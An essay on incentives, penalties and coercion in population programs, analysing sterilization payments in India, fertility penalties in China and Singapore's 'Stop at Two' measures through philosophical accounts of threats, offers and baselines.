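# Incentives, penalties and coercion in population programs

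## What population programs pay for and penalize

Population programs are government efforts to change how many children people have. Most have aimed to reduce births, and a few to increase them. Rowlands and Regmi (2022), in *The Use of Forced Sterilisation as a Key Component of Population Policy*, report that 84 countries have policies meant to lower fertility. Much of what population programs do is uncontroversial, such as giving out information and free contraceptives. But governments have also rewarded and penalized people for their decisions about having children. An incentive is a benefit that a program promises a person for limiting births, or for having more where the government wants more. A disincentive is a penalty that the government imposes, or a benefit that it withdraws, because a person had more births than the policy favors. Programs call a person who agrees to sterilization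 or contraception an acceptor. A recruiter is someone whom the program pays or orders to bring in acceptors; Indian documents use "motivator" or "promoter".

Governments turned to payments in the 1950s and 1960s partly because clinics reached so few people. India adopted a population policy in 1952, but its 4,000 family planning clinics had a negligible effect in 560,000 villages, according to Rowlands and Regmi, and the government replaced the clinic program with one built around 150,000 community workers. The National Research Council's *Diffusion Processes and Fertility Transition* (2001) describes a general move in those decades from clinics toward publicity, incentives and fieldworkers. Mosley's course notes from Johns Hopkins University, *Incentives, Disincentives and Coercion in Family Planning* (2006), add an economic argument that the number of children that suits a couple may differ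 from the number that suits society, and that a payment or a tax can adjust what the couple gains or loses by another birth. The first payments were small. Lalchandani, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Role of financial incentives in family planning services in India*, trace the earliest Indian scheme to 1956, when Tamil Nadu gave 30 rupees to men and women who accepted sterilization, to cover lost wages and aftercare.

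India and Singapore are the best-documented cases. India has for decades paid people who agree to be sterilized, and during the Emergency of 1975–1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ruled by decree, officials with quotas to fill sterilized people by force. Singapore penalized families for having a third child in the 1970s, and in the 1980s it offered rewards that varied with the mother's education. Other schemes have made food, welfare or the right to hold local office depend on family size. The same questions about incentives and coercion would arise for digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware and have interests of their own. Someone might, for example, offer them compute, the processing power and memory they need to run, in return for not copying themselves.

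### Sorting the instruments

Incentives and penalties can apply to the acceptor, a recruiter, an official or a whole community, and a single operation may involve several of them. The *Overview of the Revised Compensation Scheme*, from India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, lists payments for a vasectomy at a public facility of 1,100 rupees to the acceptor, 200 to the recruiter, 100 to the surgeon and 15 to the nurse. *Achieving the Goal of the London Summit on Family Planning*, by Hardee, Harris and colleagues, describes Chinese officials whose bonuses and promotion depended on birth quotas for their areas, and Chinese work units that lost their rewards when one couple failed to comply. An offer to one person can become pressure on another. A recruiter who earns a fee only when somebody agrees has a reason to keep asking, and so do colleagues who stand to lose a bonus.

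Whether a proposal rewards or penalizes people is usually clear. Rowlands and Regmi report that a Chinese couple who had a second child without permission could owe between 10% and 50% of their annual income for 5 to 14 years, which is clearly a penalty. The distinction is less clear when the government allocates something scarce. Singapore gave smaller families priority for apartments and primary school registration. This looks like an incentive to a couple with one child but a penalty to a couple with four, who wait longer for the same apartment. Elder and Estey (1992), in *Behavior change strategies for family planning*, treat both incentives and disincentives as kinds of reinforcement, the behavioral psychologist's term for a consequence that makes an act more likely. That may be enough to predict what people will choose, but it doesn't help decide whether anyone has wronged them, because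 a threat and an offer can influence a person's choice equally.

Population programs have used incentives and penalties other than cash. *Family planning program under fire in Bangladesh*, a 1988 Christian Science Monitor article, describes offers of food and saris, as well as cash, to poor women. China in the 1970s rewarded sterilization with grain rations and with work points, which determined how much of a commune's food and supplies people received. *Hidden in plain sight* (Boydell, Smith and Parray, 2023), a review of 92 papers on coercion and long-acting contraceptives, reports that Indian programs have offered bicycles, clothing, lottery tickets and housing for homeless families. Penalties have applied to both children and parents. Chinese children born outside the one-child plan went unregistered and had no access to public education or health care. Some Indian states restricted government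 employment and promotion for fathers of more than two children, and several have barred parents of three or more from village councils.

*Memorandum to Bernard Berelson* (Jaffe, 1969) lists other proposals then circulating among planners, including a tax on children, an end to paid maternity leave, and pensions for women who reached 45 with few children. The things that programs offer or withhold differ in more than price. A person can do without a bicycle but may need grain, and may already have had a claim to it, as a child may have had a claim to a school place.

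Programs also differ in whether the act they reward or penalize can be reversed. A woman who agrees to delay a birth can change her mind the next year, but sterilization is meant to be permanent. Implants and intrauterine devices (IUDs) are reversible only if someone will remove them. Hardee and colleagues note that many providers of the early implants refused to do so before five years were up, and the steel-ring IUD that China required after a first child had no threads and had to be removed with a hook. Payments in India rise with permanence. In the schedule that Lalchandani and colleagues reproduce, an acceptor receives 100 rupees for a contraceptive injection, 300 for an IUD after delivery, and between 1,100 and 3,000 for sterilization. Surgery keeps the acceptor off work for longer than an injection does, so some of that gap may only compensate for lost work, though it is hard to tell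 from the schedule how much.

### Compensation and incentive

A compensation payment is meant to cover an acceptor's lost wages, travel and recovery. If it covers only those costs, she ends up about as well off as before. Anything above them is a net gain, which can work as an incentive.

The ministry's scheme paid most women 600 rupees for a tubectomy, the operation that closes the fallopian tubes. If a woman earned 150 rupees a day, missed two days of work and spent 100 rupees on travel, she would have 200 rupees left.

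| | Rupees |
|---|---|
| Wages lost (2 × 150) | 300 |
| Travel | 100 |
| Amount paid | 600 |
| Net gain (600 − 400) | 200 |

With these invented costs, 400 of the 600 rupees is compensation and 200 is incentive. If the woman needs a week to recover, she loses 1,050 rupees in wages and ends up 550 rupees out of pocket. A woman with no paid work and a clinic next door keeps the full 600. A flat payment can therefore undercompensate one acceptor and reward another, and the largest net gain may go to someone who had no wages to lose.

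Official labels in India do not settle whether a payment is compensation or an incentive. The Delhi Government's *Write-Up of schemes under Family Planning Programme* gives the aim as compensation for a day's wages but lists the amounts under the heading "Financial incentive". The Manipur Government's *Schemes* uses the heading "Incentive/Compensation Packages". A minister of state at India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare told parliament that the government compensated acceptors for lost wages "with a view to encourage people" to adopt family planning.

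The amounts paid under the ministry's scheme show that officials were not simply replacing lost wages. In the lower-priority states, a woman below the official poverty line received 600 rupees for a tubectomy and a woman above it received 250, though the better-off woman had probably lost more in wages. People who chose an accredited private clinic had the operation free but received nothing for the lost day of work. This pattern does not prove that officials meant the money as a lure, because a government short of money might also decide to compensate the poor first.

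The evidence is mixed on whether payments influenced people's decisions to be sterilized. EngenderHealth's *Delivering Quality Sterilization Services in the Post-Cairo Era* (2002) cites research from Bangladesh and India suggesting that payment did not motivate the large majority of clients, and that it could remove a barrier to getting the operation. USAID, the United States aid agency, called its contributions in Bangladesh "compensation payments". But a World Bank report on Bangladesh, quoted in the magazine article *Population Patrol*, found that the payment acted as a positive incentive in "a substantial minority of cases", disproportionately among men, the very poor and people in an economic crisis. Both findings can be true, because a sum that matters little to most clients may be decisive for someone who has run out of food.

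*Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* (Woskie and Roseman, 2025) used a national household survey from India and found that 55.7% of sterilized women had received a payment. Of those women, 46.8% had received more than they spent on the procedure. Their reported spending may leave out lost wages, in which case the share who gained money overall is lower.

### Three uses of "coercive"

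People who call a program coercive may mean that the acceptor's consent is not valid, that whoever made the proposal is to blame, or that the policy is wrong. These claims are often made together, but each can be true without the others.

American courts made Norplant, a contraceptive implant, a condition of probation. According to Boydell and colleagues, the American Bar Association held in 1993 that a woman's consent was illusory when the alternative was prison. If that is right, a doctor who inserts the implant has acted without valid consent, even if the woman signed a consent form.

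Hardee and colleagues write that health workers in Peru in the 1990s confirmed that they had to meet the government's sterilization targets and could lose their jobs if they failed. Saying that the government coerced these workers shifts some of the blame for what they did to patients onto the officials who set the targets, but not necessarily all of it, because a threat of dismissal excuses less than a threat of death. Consent can also fail when hardly anyone is to blame. Woskie and Roseman point out that a provider who has few methods to offer may leave a patient without a real choice while intending no harm.

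Coercion does not always make a policy wrong. A speeding fine is a threat, for example, but most people think it is justified. A policy can also be wrong for reasons other than coercion, such as discrimination. A government that paid only a disliked minority to have fewer children would wrong its members, even if everyone who took the money consented freely and ended up better off.

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "coercion" for several different wrongs. Most accounts start by defining coercion as getting a person to act by a threat that leaves them no reasonable alternative; philosophers dispute whether an offer can ever coerce. Undue inducement is a reward that leads a person to misjudge risks or act against their own settled interests. Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, which can happen even when that person consents and gains.

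### Violations and red flags

In a 2014 article published by the Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive health research organization, Hardee and colleagues define coercion in family planning as "actions or factors that compromise individual autonomy, agency or liberty" through force, violence, intimidation or manipulation. They count it as an outright violation to enforce a limit on the number of births, to make contraception mandatory, or to carry out a procedure without the client's knowledge or against her will.

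They then name three red flags that need watching because they can lead to coercion: social pressure to adopt family planning, the use of contraceptive uptake as a performance target, and incentives or disincentives. Each resembles a harmless practice, such as asking village leaders to speak in favor of contraception, setting goals for program managers, or refunding a bus fare.

Hardee and colleagues deliberately keep the list of violations short because a very broad definition would incriminate every program, and false charges do damage. In the 1980s a rumor spread that 57% of the women of East Timor were using injectable contraceptives under Indonesian coercion. Only 7% of women there used any contraceptive, and 57% of those used the injectable, or about 4% of all women there. Investigators found no evidence of coercion, but the rumor persisted for decades and left donors reluctant to pay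 for contraception there.

Hardee and colleagues would test whether an incentive has a coercive effect by asking clients whether they would have made the same decision without it. The answer is useful, but it identifies payments that made a difference, a much larger group than payments that coerced. Wages, for example, make a difference to whether people turn up for work. The list also puts gifts and fines under the same red flag, while it counts enforced birth limits as violations. But China enforced its limit partly through fines, so a heavy enough disincentive becomes a violation, and the list does not define the point at which this happens.

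Other specialists draw the line between incentives and coercion differently. Woskie and Roseman rely on a 2014 statement by United Nations agencies that nobody may use incentives to induce a person to accept sterilization, and they treat consent as invalid when this rule is broken. Rowlands and Regmi call any incentive for sterilization coercive but accept compensation for wages, food and transport. Mosley uses the word "coercion" only for direct government intervention in a couple's reproductive life, typically backed by stringent penalties. Rowlands and Regmi would say that the program coerced the woman with the net gain of 200 rupees, Hardee and colleagues would want to ask her some questions, and Mosley would say that she received only an incentive. They could agree on every fact about her wages and bus fare and still disagree about whether she was coerced, because none of them has said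 what she would have to lose by refusing the money before the proposal counted as a threat.

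## Threats, offers and the baseline between them

If a woman turns down 600 rupees for a tubectomy and nothing else changes, she has lost nothing. But if an official removes her from the ration list for refusing, she is worse off, and most philosophers would call his proposal a threat. They compare the outcomes of accepting and refusing with a baseline, the situation she would have been in without the proposal.

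Let C be the outcome if a person complies with a proposal, R the outcome if she refuses, and B the baseline. C and R include only what the other side does to her or for her. They leave out what she would give up, such as a wallet or a third child, because its value affects her choice but not the kind of proposal she faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of an armed robber and a salesman. The robber will hurt a passerby who keeps her valuables, when she would normally go unharmed, so R is below B. A customer who declines the salesman's vacation package is left as she was before he spoke to her, so R equals B. The wording of a proposal doesn't determine which kind it is, since "your money or your life" could describe either a robbery or a drug company's price for a life-saving cure.

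| | Outcome on compliance (C) | Outcome on refusal (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Above B | At B or higher |
| Threat | At B or lower | Below B |
| Throffer | Above B | Below B |

A throffer combines a threat with an offer. For example, an official might promise land to people who accept sterilization and threaten to take ration cards from people who refuse. The encyclopedia classifies throffers as threats because refusing leaves the person below the baseline.

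Suppose a couple with two children has an income of 100 and the government wants them to stop there. It can pay them a bonus of 20 for stopping, which leaves them with 120 if they comply (C) and 100 if they refuse (R). Or it can charge them 20 for a third child, which leaves them with 100 if they comply and 80 if they refuse. In both cases, complying leaves them 20 better off than refusing. But if the baseline (B) is the 100 they had before, the bonus is an offer and the charge is a threat.

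The table below also shows how much a third child is worth to each of three couples, in the same units and after subtracting the child's ordinary costs. Each couple chooses the option that leaves it best off.

| Value of a third child | No scheme | Bonus of 20 | Charge of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, stops at two | 120, stops at two | 100, stops at two |
| 15 | 115, has a third | 120, stops at two | 100, stops at two |
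| 30 | 130, has a third | 130, has a third | 110, has a third |

Only the couple in the middle row changes its decision, and it does so under both schemes. Yet every couple ends up 20 units worse off under the charge than under the bonus. The comparison assumes that every couple can pay the 20 units. A poor family may not be able to, so a charge could prevent births that a bonus of the same size would not.

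### Nozick's slave

The American philosopher Robert Nozick set the terms of the modern debate in a 1969 essay. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, lists his conditions for one person coercing another into not doing something. Roughly, the coercer threatens the other person with a consequence if she does it, partly to make the act less attractive to her. She knows about the threat, she would be worse off suffering the consequence than giving up the act, and she gives it up partly to avoid the consequence.

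The condition about the coercer's reason separates threats from warnings. An employer might announce that his business will close if the workers vote for a union. This is a threat if he has committed himself to closing in order to deter the vote, and a warning if he would have closed anyway and only wants them to know. Similarly, a higher hospital fee for third deliveries is closer to a warning if those deliveries cost more to perform, and a threat if the government raised the fee to discourage couples from having a third child.

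Nozick also requires that a threat work before it counts as coercion. Of the three couples in the table, the charge could coerce only the one in the middle row. The couple who never wanted a third child needed no threat, and the couple who have the child and pay have not given in. Most later writers accept this condition, though some would call the proposal coercive even if nobody yields. The condition makes it hard to establish how many people a program coerces, because couples whom the charge deterred look just like couples who would have stopped anyway.

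The baseline is obvious in the robber's case but harder to identify in another of Nozick's cases. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave has done. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. On the predicted baseline, the slave would be beaten anyway, so refusing leaves him no worse off and the proposal is an offer. On the moral baseline, nobody may own or beat him, so the proposal is a threat.

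Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so the owner is threatening him. The same rule can pick out the predicted baseline. Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) describes Nozick's case of a supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 and one day demands that the addict also do a disagreeable task. Nobody owes the addict drugs, but he prefers the usual arrangement to going without, and compared with that arrangement, the supplier is threatening him.

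In effect, Nozick sets B at whichever of the two baselines the recipient ranks higher. A government therefore can't turn a threat into an offer by making the deprivation routine. If officials regularly keep unregistered children out of school, and the children have a right to be there, then making a school place conditional on the mother's sterilization is a threat. The rule also limits what a generous government can do, because once it has regularly paid more than it owed, the usual payment becomes the higher baseline.

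### Other ways to set the baseline

Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, objected in 1973 that using the normal course of events as the baseline wrongly treats a price rise as a threat. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they normally are, but he is only making a poorer offer. According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout on Frankfurt from the same ethics course, he proposed a subtraction baseline instead, which is what would have happened if the proposer had not intervened. Without the merchant, the customers would have no goods, so a customer who refuses the new price is no worse off than the baseline.

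Frankfurt made an exception for a merchant who has the customer in his power, meaning that she cannot readily get the goods elsewhere, she needs them to avoid a serious decline in her welfare, and he demands an unfair or improper price. His refusal to sell is then a threat. The fairness of the price also explains why a judge who tells a convicted thief to pay a $50 fine or go to prison for ten years is both threatening him with prison and offering him a bargain.

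The subtraction baseline is hard to apply to a government that owns most of the housing. If we subtract only a rule that puts small families first in the queue, a family with four children would have waited less, so the rule leaves it below B. If we subtract the whole housing program, there is no public apartment to wait for, so nearly anything the family receives is a gain. Under Frankfurt's exception, refusing the family an apartment might be a threat, but only if the family has nowhere else to go and if it is improper to attach a condition about births to housing, which supporters of the rule would deny.

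According to Kiener's entry *Coercion* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Lyons objected in 1975 to letting the recipient's preferences determine the baseline. On Lyons's own formula, an offer is coercive if two conditions hold. The proposer knows that the recipient is rationally reluctant to accept his terms, and the recipient knows either that she has a right to the benefit on easier terms or that he would have given it to her on easier terms if he had not seen a chance to trade. Suppose a nurse will treat a sick child only if the mother accepts an IUD. The proposal fits the formula if the mother knows either that the law entitles her child to free treatment or that the clinic has always treated children free as a kindness.

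Michael Gorr gave preferences a larger role than Nozick had, letting them settle every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that people would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a company that cuts off customers who don't pay would seem to be coercing them.

Joel Feinberg criticized both of Nozick's baselines and in 1986 built an account that avoids them. He asked how much pressure the recipient feels, given how unwelcome she finds each alternative. This test has some awkward results, since a threat to pat someone on the back would coerce a person who dreaded it enough, and a very tempting offer could coerce too. But Feinberg's description of what a coercer does to a person's options is useful here. The coercer makes it impossible to both refuse and escape the consequence. Before the charge of 20, a couple could have a third child and keep all 100 units, and afterward they can't,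 whereas a bonus leaves them able to do both.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is the book from which most recent work starts. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout on it, sets out his three tests for finding a baseline:

- The statistical test uses what would normally and predictably have happened, which is the predicted baseline.
- The moral test uses what the recipient has a right to.
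- The phenomenological test uses the recipient's own sense of where she stands.

A rescuer who will pull a drowning man out of the water only for $10,000 is making an offer under the statistical test, because the man would otherwise drown. If the rescuer has a duty to save him, the proposal is a threat under the moral test.

The three tests might give different answers about the family with four children. If large families have waited ten years for an apartment ever since the housing program began, a ten-year wait leaves this family at the statistical baseline. The same wait puts the family below the moral baseline if every citizen has an equal claim to public housing. And the parents may experience the wait as a punishment if they have watched neighbors with one child move in ahead of them, regardless of what the rules entitled them to. Wertheimer was content to use different tests for different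 purposes. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, his analysis seems to need the moral test for deciding whether a proposal is wrongful, or whether someone who gave in is responsible for what she did.

### When a threat coerces

Some threats are too weak to coerce anybody. Zimmerman imagines someone who demands $199 and will otherwise throw ink on the victim's $200 white blazer. Giving in saves the victim a dollar. Zimmerman thinks a threat is coercive only if refusing would leave the victim worse off than giving in by more than some threshold, but he doesn't claim to know where the threshold lies.

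In Wertheimer's view, a proposer coerces someone only if he threatens to make her worse off than she has a right to be and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Whether she has a reasonable choice depends on the demand as well as the threat. The threat of a beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but it would not justify committing murder.

A couple with an income of 1,000 could easily pay a charge of 20 for a third child. They could reasonably have the child, so the charge wouldn't coerce them even if it were unjust. A couple with an income of 40 might have to go hungry to pay it. The Chinese charges for an unauthorized second child, which ran for years, must have left many couples with no reasonable way to have one. On Wertheimer's view, a critic who calls those charges coercive must also show that the couples had a right to have the child without penalty.

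Critics of moral baselines call them circular. If coercion is a threat to violate someone's rights, nobody can show that a charge is coercive without first assuming that it is wrong, so coercion can't be what makes it wrong. Zimmerman asks who would care whether the wage bargain is coercive once people have settled whether capitalist employers act within their rights. He thinks that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, and that a definition in terms of rights leaves this out.

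Defenders of the moral baseline reply with cases in which only a right seems to determine whether someone is coerced. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, adapts two such cases from Wertheimer. In the first, a private pharmacist charges a customer $50 for medicine he urgently needs, a reasonable price that he can easily afford. In the second, a publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the medicine free, demands $50 before handing it over. Both customers must pay or go without, but only the second could justly ask for his money back on the ground that the pharmacist coerced him, because the medicine was already his by right.

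Critics can avoid the circularity when they can establish the right on other grounds. Suppose a law gives every resident free hospital care, and a hospital starts charging mothers of three unless they agree to sterilization. A critic can point to the law, show that some of the mothers couldn't pay and had no other safe place to give birth, and conclude that their consent to the operation was invalid. That conclusion goes well beyond the premise that they were entitled to free care. The argument becomes circular when the only right critics can cite is a right to have children without penalty, because supporters of the charge deny that this right exists. Critics then have to defend the right directly, and calling the charge coercive doesn't help them do that.

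Garnett accepts the moral baseline for deciding whether someone acted wrongly or whether consent is binding. But he argues that "coercion" also names the bad condition of being subject to another's will, which people can suffer even when nobody has violated their rights. His examples include a man who stops driving drunk only because the law threatens him with a fair penalty. On this view, a couple deterred by a fair charge would still have a complaint, though not that the government had wronged them.

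### Who pays for the bonus, and for how long

The bonus of 20 looked like a plain offer because the example left out who paid for it. Suppose instead that 100 couples have 100 units each and 60 of them stop at two children. The government funds the bonuses with an equal levy on all 100 couples. The bonuses cost 60 × 20 = 1,200, so each couple pays 12. A couple who stops at two ends up with 100 − 12 + 20 = 108, and a couple who has a third child ends up with 88.

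Now take the charge of 20 for a third child, and suppose that the government shares out the proceeds equally. Forty couples pay 800 between them, and all 100 couples get 8 back. A couple who stops at two has 108. A couple who has a third child has 100 − 20 + 8 = 88. The two schemes have exactly the same outcomes, and this doesn't depend on the number 60. If s is the share of couples who stop and b is the size of the bonus or charge, then under both schemes:

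- C = 100 + (1 − s)b
- R = 100 − sb

The levy is close to 20 when nearly everybody stops at two, so couples who stop have about 100 and the others have about 80, as they would under a plain charge with no rebate. When hardly anybody stops, the levy is close to zero and the scheme works like a free bonus.

Whether the levied bonus is an offer depends on the baseline. Compared with having no scheme at all, B is 100, C is above it and R is below it, so the proposal is a throffer. If couples would owe the levy in any case, B is 88 and the proposal is an offer. A defender might say that the levy is ordinary taxation, and that nobody has a right to keep what a fair tax takes. But someone could say the same of the charge with a rebate, which would leave couples with the same amount of money.

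The classification can also change over time. Suppose foreign aid pays for the bonus, so there is no levy, and the government has paid it for a generation. Most couples stop at two, receive 120 and plan their lives around it. A couple thinking about a third child will probably see getting only 100 as a loss of 20. By the phenomenological test, B has risen to 120 and the offer has become a threat. By the statistical test, it is still an offer, because couples with three children have always received 100 and this couple was never going to get both the bonus and a third child.

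The statistical test gives a different answer if the government had been paying 20 to every couple, regardless of family size, and then restricted the payment to couples who stop at two. This couple would have had 120 with a third child and will now have 100, so the proposal is a threat even if nobody had a right to the money. Lyons described a donor who has given money to a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing, and the demand may well be just, but Zimmerman still calls this a coercive threat. By the moral test, it matters whether years of payment have given couples a claim to the money. A couple who took on a mortgage because the government had promised the allowance would have a stronger claim than one who had never counted on it.

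### Coercion as enforcement

Scott Anderson, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, thinks that the search for a baseline draws attention away from the person doing the coercing. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) defines coercion as a use of power in which one party creates or draws on a large advantage over another to constrain broadly what the other can do. Imprisonment is a clear example, even though a prisoner need not have received any proposal. Threats work because someone with this kind of power can make meeting his demand a condition of almost everything else the other person wants to do.

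In Anderson's example, Smith threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer unless Jones hands over $50. Whether this puts any real pressure on Jones depends on whether he can lock the car in a garage, hit back or rely on the police, and none of these facts appears in C, R or B.

Frankfurt argued that it makes no difference to a man's freedom whether he avoids a path because someone will start an avalanche there or because an avalanche is likely anyway. Anderson argues in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008) that the human source of a threat matters a great deal. A coercer picks his victims, can increase his demands, and may return with new ones after someone gives in.

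For Anderson, whether a penalty is coercive depends less on its size than on the power behind it. A private club may charge its members more for breaking a rule than a city charges for bad parking, but a member who doesn't care about the club can leave. A driver who ignores a parking fine faces rising penalties and eventually force. On this view, even a small charge for a third child would be coercive if the state enforced it, and it would constrain all three couples in the earlier table, including the couple who never wanted another child. Anderson likewise counts laws against murder as coercive, even if everyone who obeys them would have done so anyway.

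This makes coercion much more common, and it makes "coercive" a weaker criticism. Anderson compares a gunman who robs a passerby with a police officer who threatens the gunman to make him stop. The officer may be fully justified, but he uses much the same technique, and Anderson wants to identify the technique without first judging its purpose. If a threat must violate rights in order to coerce, then a just state that jails criminals isn't coercing anyone, a conclusion that William Edmundson has drawn and Anderson finds hard to accept. But under Anderson's account, deciding when coercion excuses a person for what she did requires further moral judgments. Kiener notes that philosophers who define coercion without moral terms often face the same difficulty with consent. A surgeon would need more than Anderson's definition to determine whether a patient has validly agreed to sterilization.

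The account makes the most practical difference where a government controls hospitals, housing and schools. Anderson argues that economic power can coerce when one party, or a few acting together, can keep a person from goods that she needs for a wide range of activities, and his examples include housing, education and medical care. If a family is sent to the back of the housing queue because it has four children, someone using a baseline would ask whether the family was entitled to an apartment sooner, or would have had one sooner without the rule. Anderson would ask whether it can get an apartment from anybody else. The delay is an inconvenience if there are plenty of private landlords, but if the government is the only realistic landlord, it can use the queue to enforce its decision about family size. That would be so even if the family had no right to the apartment and officials described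 the rule as a reward for smaller families.

Cash bonuses, by contrast, are offers, and Anderson says that offers do not in general use this kind of power. A couple who turns down a bonus of 20 units defies nobody. If a levy pays for the bonus, the state does use its power to collect the levy, but it collects from every couple regardless of how many children they have. This may give Anderson a way to distinguish the levied bonus from the charge with a rebate, although couples end up with the same money under both.

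Anderson may still need a baseline. He writes that competition makes it harder for one supplier to keep people from getting goods on terms that reflect the goods' underlying costs. By that standard, a public hospital that charges more for each successive birth misuses its position only if the fee exceeds the cost of the delivery, and that cost is itself a kind of baseline. Anderson also leaves out cases in which people are to blame for their own weak position. A government might say that parents of four brought their housing problem on themselves. He could answer that a fourth child made the family need more space, but the government made that child a reason to keep them waiting for housing.

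## Singapore's penalties for a third child

Between 1968 and 1974, Singapore's government charged large families more for some services and gave them a weaker claim to others, but it never outlawed a third child. The slogan "Girl or Boy, Two Is Enough" appeared in 1972, and the campaign became known as "Stop at Two". The standard history, *Population Policies and Programmes in Singapore* by the demographer Saw Swee-Hock (2016), covers maternity leave, delivery fees, income tax, public housing and school registration. *Effects of social disincentive policies on fertility behavior in Singapore* (Tan, Lee and Ratnam, 1978) lists the same five as the "social disincentive policies" of 1973.

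Several older rules had favored large families. In a 1963 speech quoted in *Incentives and Disincentives* (2017), Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew complained that the more children a man had, the more public housing points, welfare and tax relief he received. Until 1968, a household needed at least five members to qualify for a public apartment.

Paid maternity leave was the first benefit the government restricted. According to *Fertility Policies and Programmes* (2015), working women had received it regardless of how many children they had. The Employment Act of 1968 set the leave at eight weeks and limited it to the first three children, and in 1973 the government limited it to the first two.

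In April 1969, the delivery fee in government hospitals rose from S$10 to S$50 for mothers who already had three children. From August 1973, the fee depended on birth order and class of ward. In class C, the cheapest, the first four births cost S$50, S$75, S$100 and S$200. In class A, they cost S$250, S$300, S$350 and S$400.

The government also limited income tax relief to three children, down from five. In 1972, it stopped giving large families priority for public apartments, and the next year it gave small families priority instead. Families with three or fewer children could sublet rooms under certain conditions. Fourth and later children got lower priority for the primary school their parents wanted.

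| Measure | Rule from 1973 | First child affected |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery fee | Rose with each birth | Second |
| Paid maternity leave | First two births only | Third |
| Public housing | Highest priority for two children or fewer | Third |
| Income tax relief | First three children only | Fourth |
| School registration | Lower priority after the third child | Fourth |

### The way out through sterilization

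Parents could avoid some of these penalties if one of them was sterilized. Hospitals waived the delivery fee if the mother had the operation after giving birth, or if her husband had one within a month. A government employee with more than two children could again receive paid maternity leave, for as long as her doctor prescribed, if she was sterilized after a delivery or an abortion. In 1974, children gained priority in school registration if either parent had been sterilized, according to *Population Position Paper 1988* (1988) by AWARE, a Singaporean women's association. That rule could also lower a third child's priority if neither parent had been sterilized.

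The higher fees were not simply a way to recover costs, since the waiver applied if the mother agreed to be sterilized afterward, which did not reduce the hospital's cost for the delivery. In Nozick's terms, the fees were closer to threats than to warnings.

The waiver also created a second proposal, which reached the mother after the birth. A mother who had just had her fourth child in a class C ward owed $200 if she declined sterilization and nothing if she accepted. Compared with the $200 bill, this was an offer of $200. But a first delivery in the same ward cost $50, as a fourth had in 1970. If $50 is the baseline, accepting left her $50 better off and refusing left her $150 worse off, so the proposal was a throffer. Like Nozick's slave owner, the government was offering relief from a burden it had imposed.

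Kee (2022), in *The Early Days of Family Planning in Singapore*, reports complaints in the 1970s about "tactless" nurses. One mother complained that a nurse kept pressing the advantages of sterilization on her before she had recovered. Rowlands and Regmi conclude that Singapore's incentive system "cannot be considered to be voluntary". This is too sweeping for women who wanted no more children and were glad to save the fee, but more plausible for a mother who had no other way to pay.

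### The bed, the apartment and the leave

The delivery fee was a threat under the statistical test when it was new. The UK Parliament's 1956 record *hospital charges* lists 93.5% of hospital beds in Singapore, then a British colony, as free. In 1967 Lee still described hospitals and maternity clinics as free for families of any size, so parents in 1973 had good reason to expect a nearly free delivery. By 1980, the higher fee had become the normal price for a couple planning a fourth child.

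The moral test depends on what the subsidy was for. If the government owed women a safe delivery because they needed one, a mother's claim was as strong at her fourth birth as at her first, but if the subsidy was a favor, the government could limit how many each family got. A defender could add that $200 may still have been less than the cost of the delivery, in which case the hospital was only giving the mother a smaller gift. Under Lyons's formula, the proposal would still be coercive if she was rationally reluctant to accept its terms, because the hospital would have charged her less had the government not wanted to influence her family size.

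In 1972 Singapore ended the priority that large families had for public apartments. This was a threat by the statistical test, because it left them worse off than they had expected to be. But it is hard to see what is wrong with putting everyone in the same queue, unless a family that needs more space has a right to go first. In 1973 the government put families with four children behind others who needed less room. A critic who thinks that citizens have an equal claim to public housing can object to the 1973 change and accept the 1972 one.

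On Anderson's view, the housing rule was coercive if large families could not get an apartment elsewhere. About 80% of Singaporeans now live in government-subsidized apartments, according to *Childlessness, Social Network Profiles in Midlife and Late Adulthood*. The share was smaller in the early 1970s, but the alternative for a poor family was often a room in an overcrowded shophouse. The government also dominated maternity care, and one government hospital, Kandang Kerbau, delivered most of the country's babies.

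This market power may also affect the government's obligations. Because the government taxes large families as well as small ones and has taken on the job of housing most of the population, it has less freedom than a private landlord to choose tenants for reasons unrelated to housing. Supporters of the rule could reply that family size *is* related to housing, because a growing population would lengthen the queue for everyone.

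Maternity leave differs because private employers, rather than the government, paid most of it, and the 1973 amendment released them from a legal duty. The leave was presumably meant to let a woman recover and look after a newborn, and she needs that as much after a third birth as after a first. This counts against the argument that the law could take the entitlement away because it had created it. The moral complaint about tax relief is weaker, whether relief is seen as a subsidy or as recognition that a larger family can afford less tax. Relief already stopped at five children, and a family too poor to owe income tax lost nothing when the limit fell to three.

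### The child's place in school

Giving fourth children lower priority in school admissions penalized them for their parents' decision. They could still get an education, which China denied to unregistered children, but they had a worse chance of getting into the school their parents preferred.

The child's lower priority is hard to describe as a price. A mother who pays $200 for a delivery gets the delivery, and she and her husband can decide what the household will go without to pay for it. The child gets nothing in return for the lower priority and could not have avoided it. The parents can take the burden on themselves only by agreeing to sterilization, not by paying extra or giving up something else.

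The other penalties also reached children. A family that loses several weeks' wages has less to spend on food, and children live in the crowded room while their parents wait for an apartment. This makes the line between the two kinds of penalty less sharp. But a delivery fee can deter a couple even if they shield their children from its effects. The school penalty deters them only because they care about what happens to the child, so it uses the child's disadvantage to put pressure on the parents.

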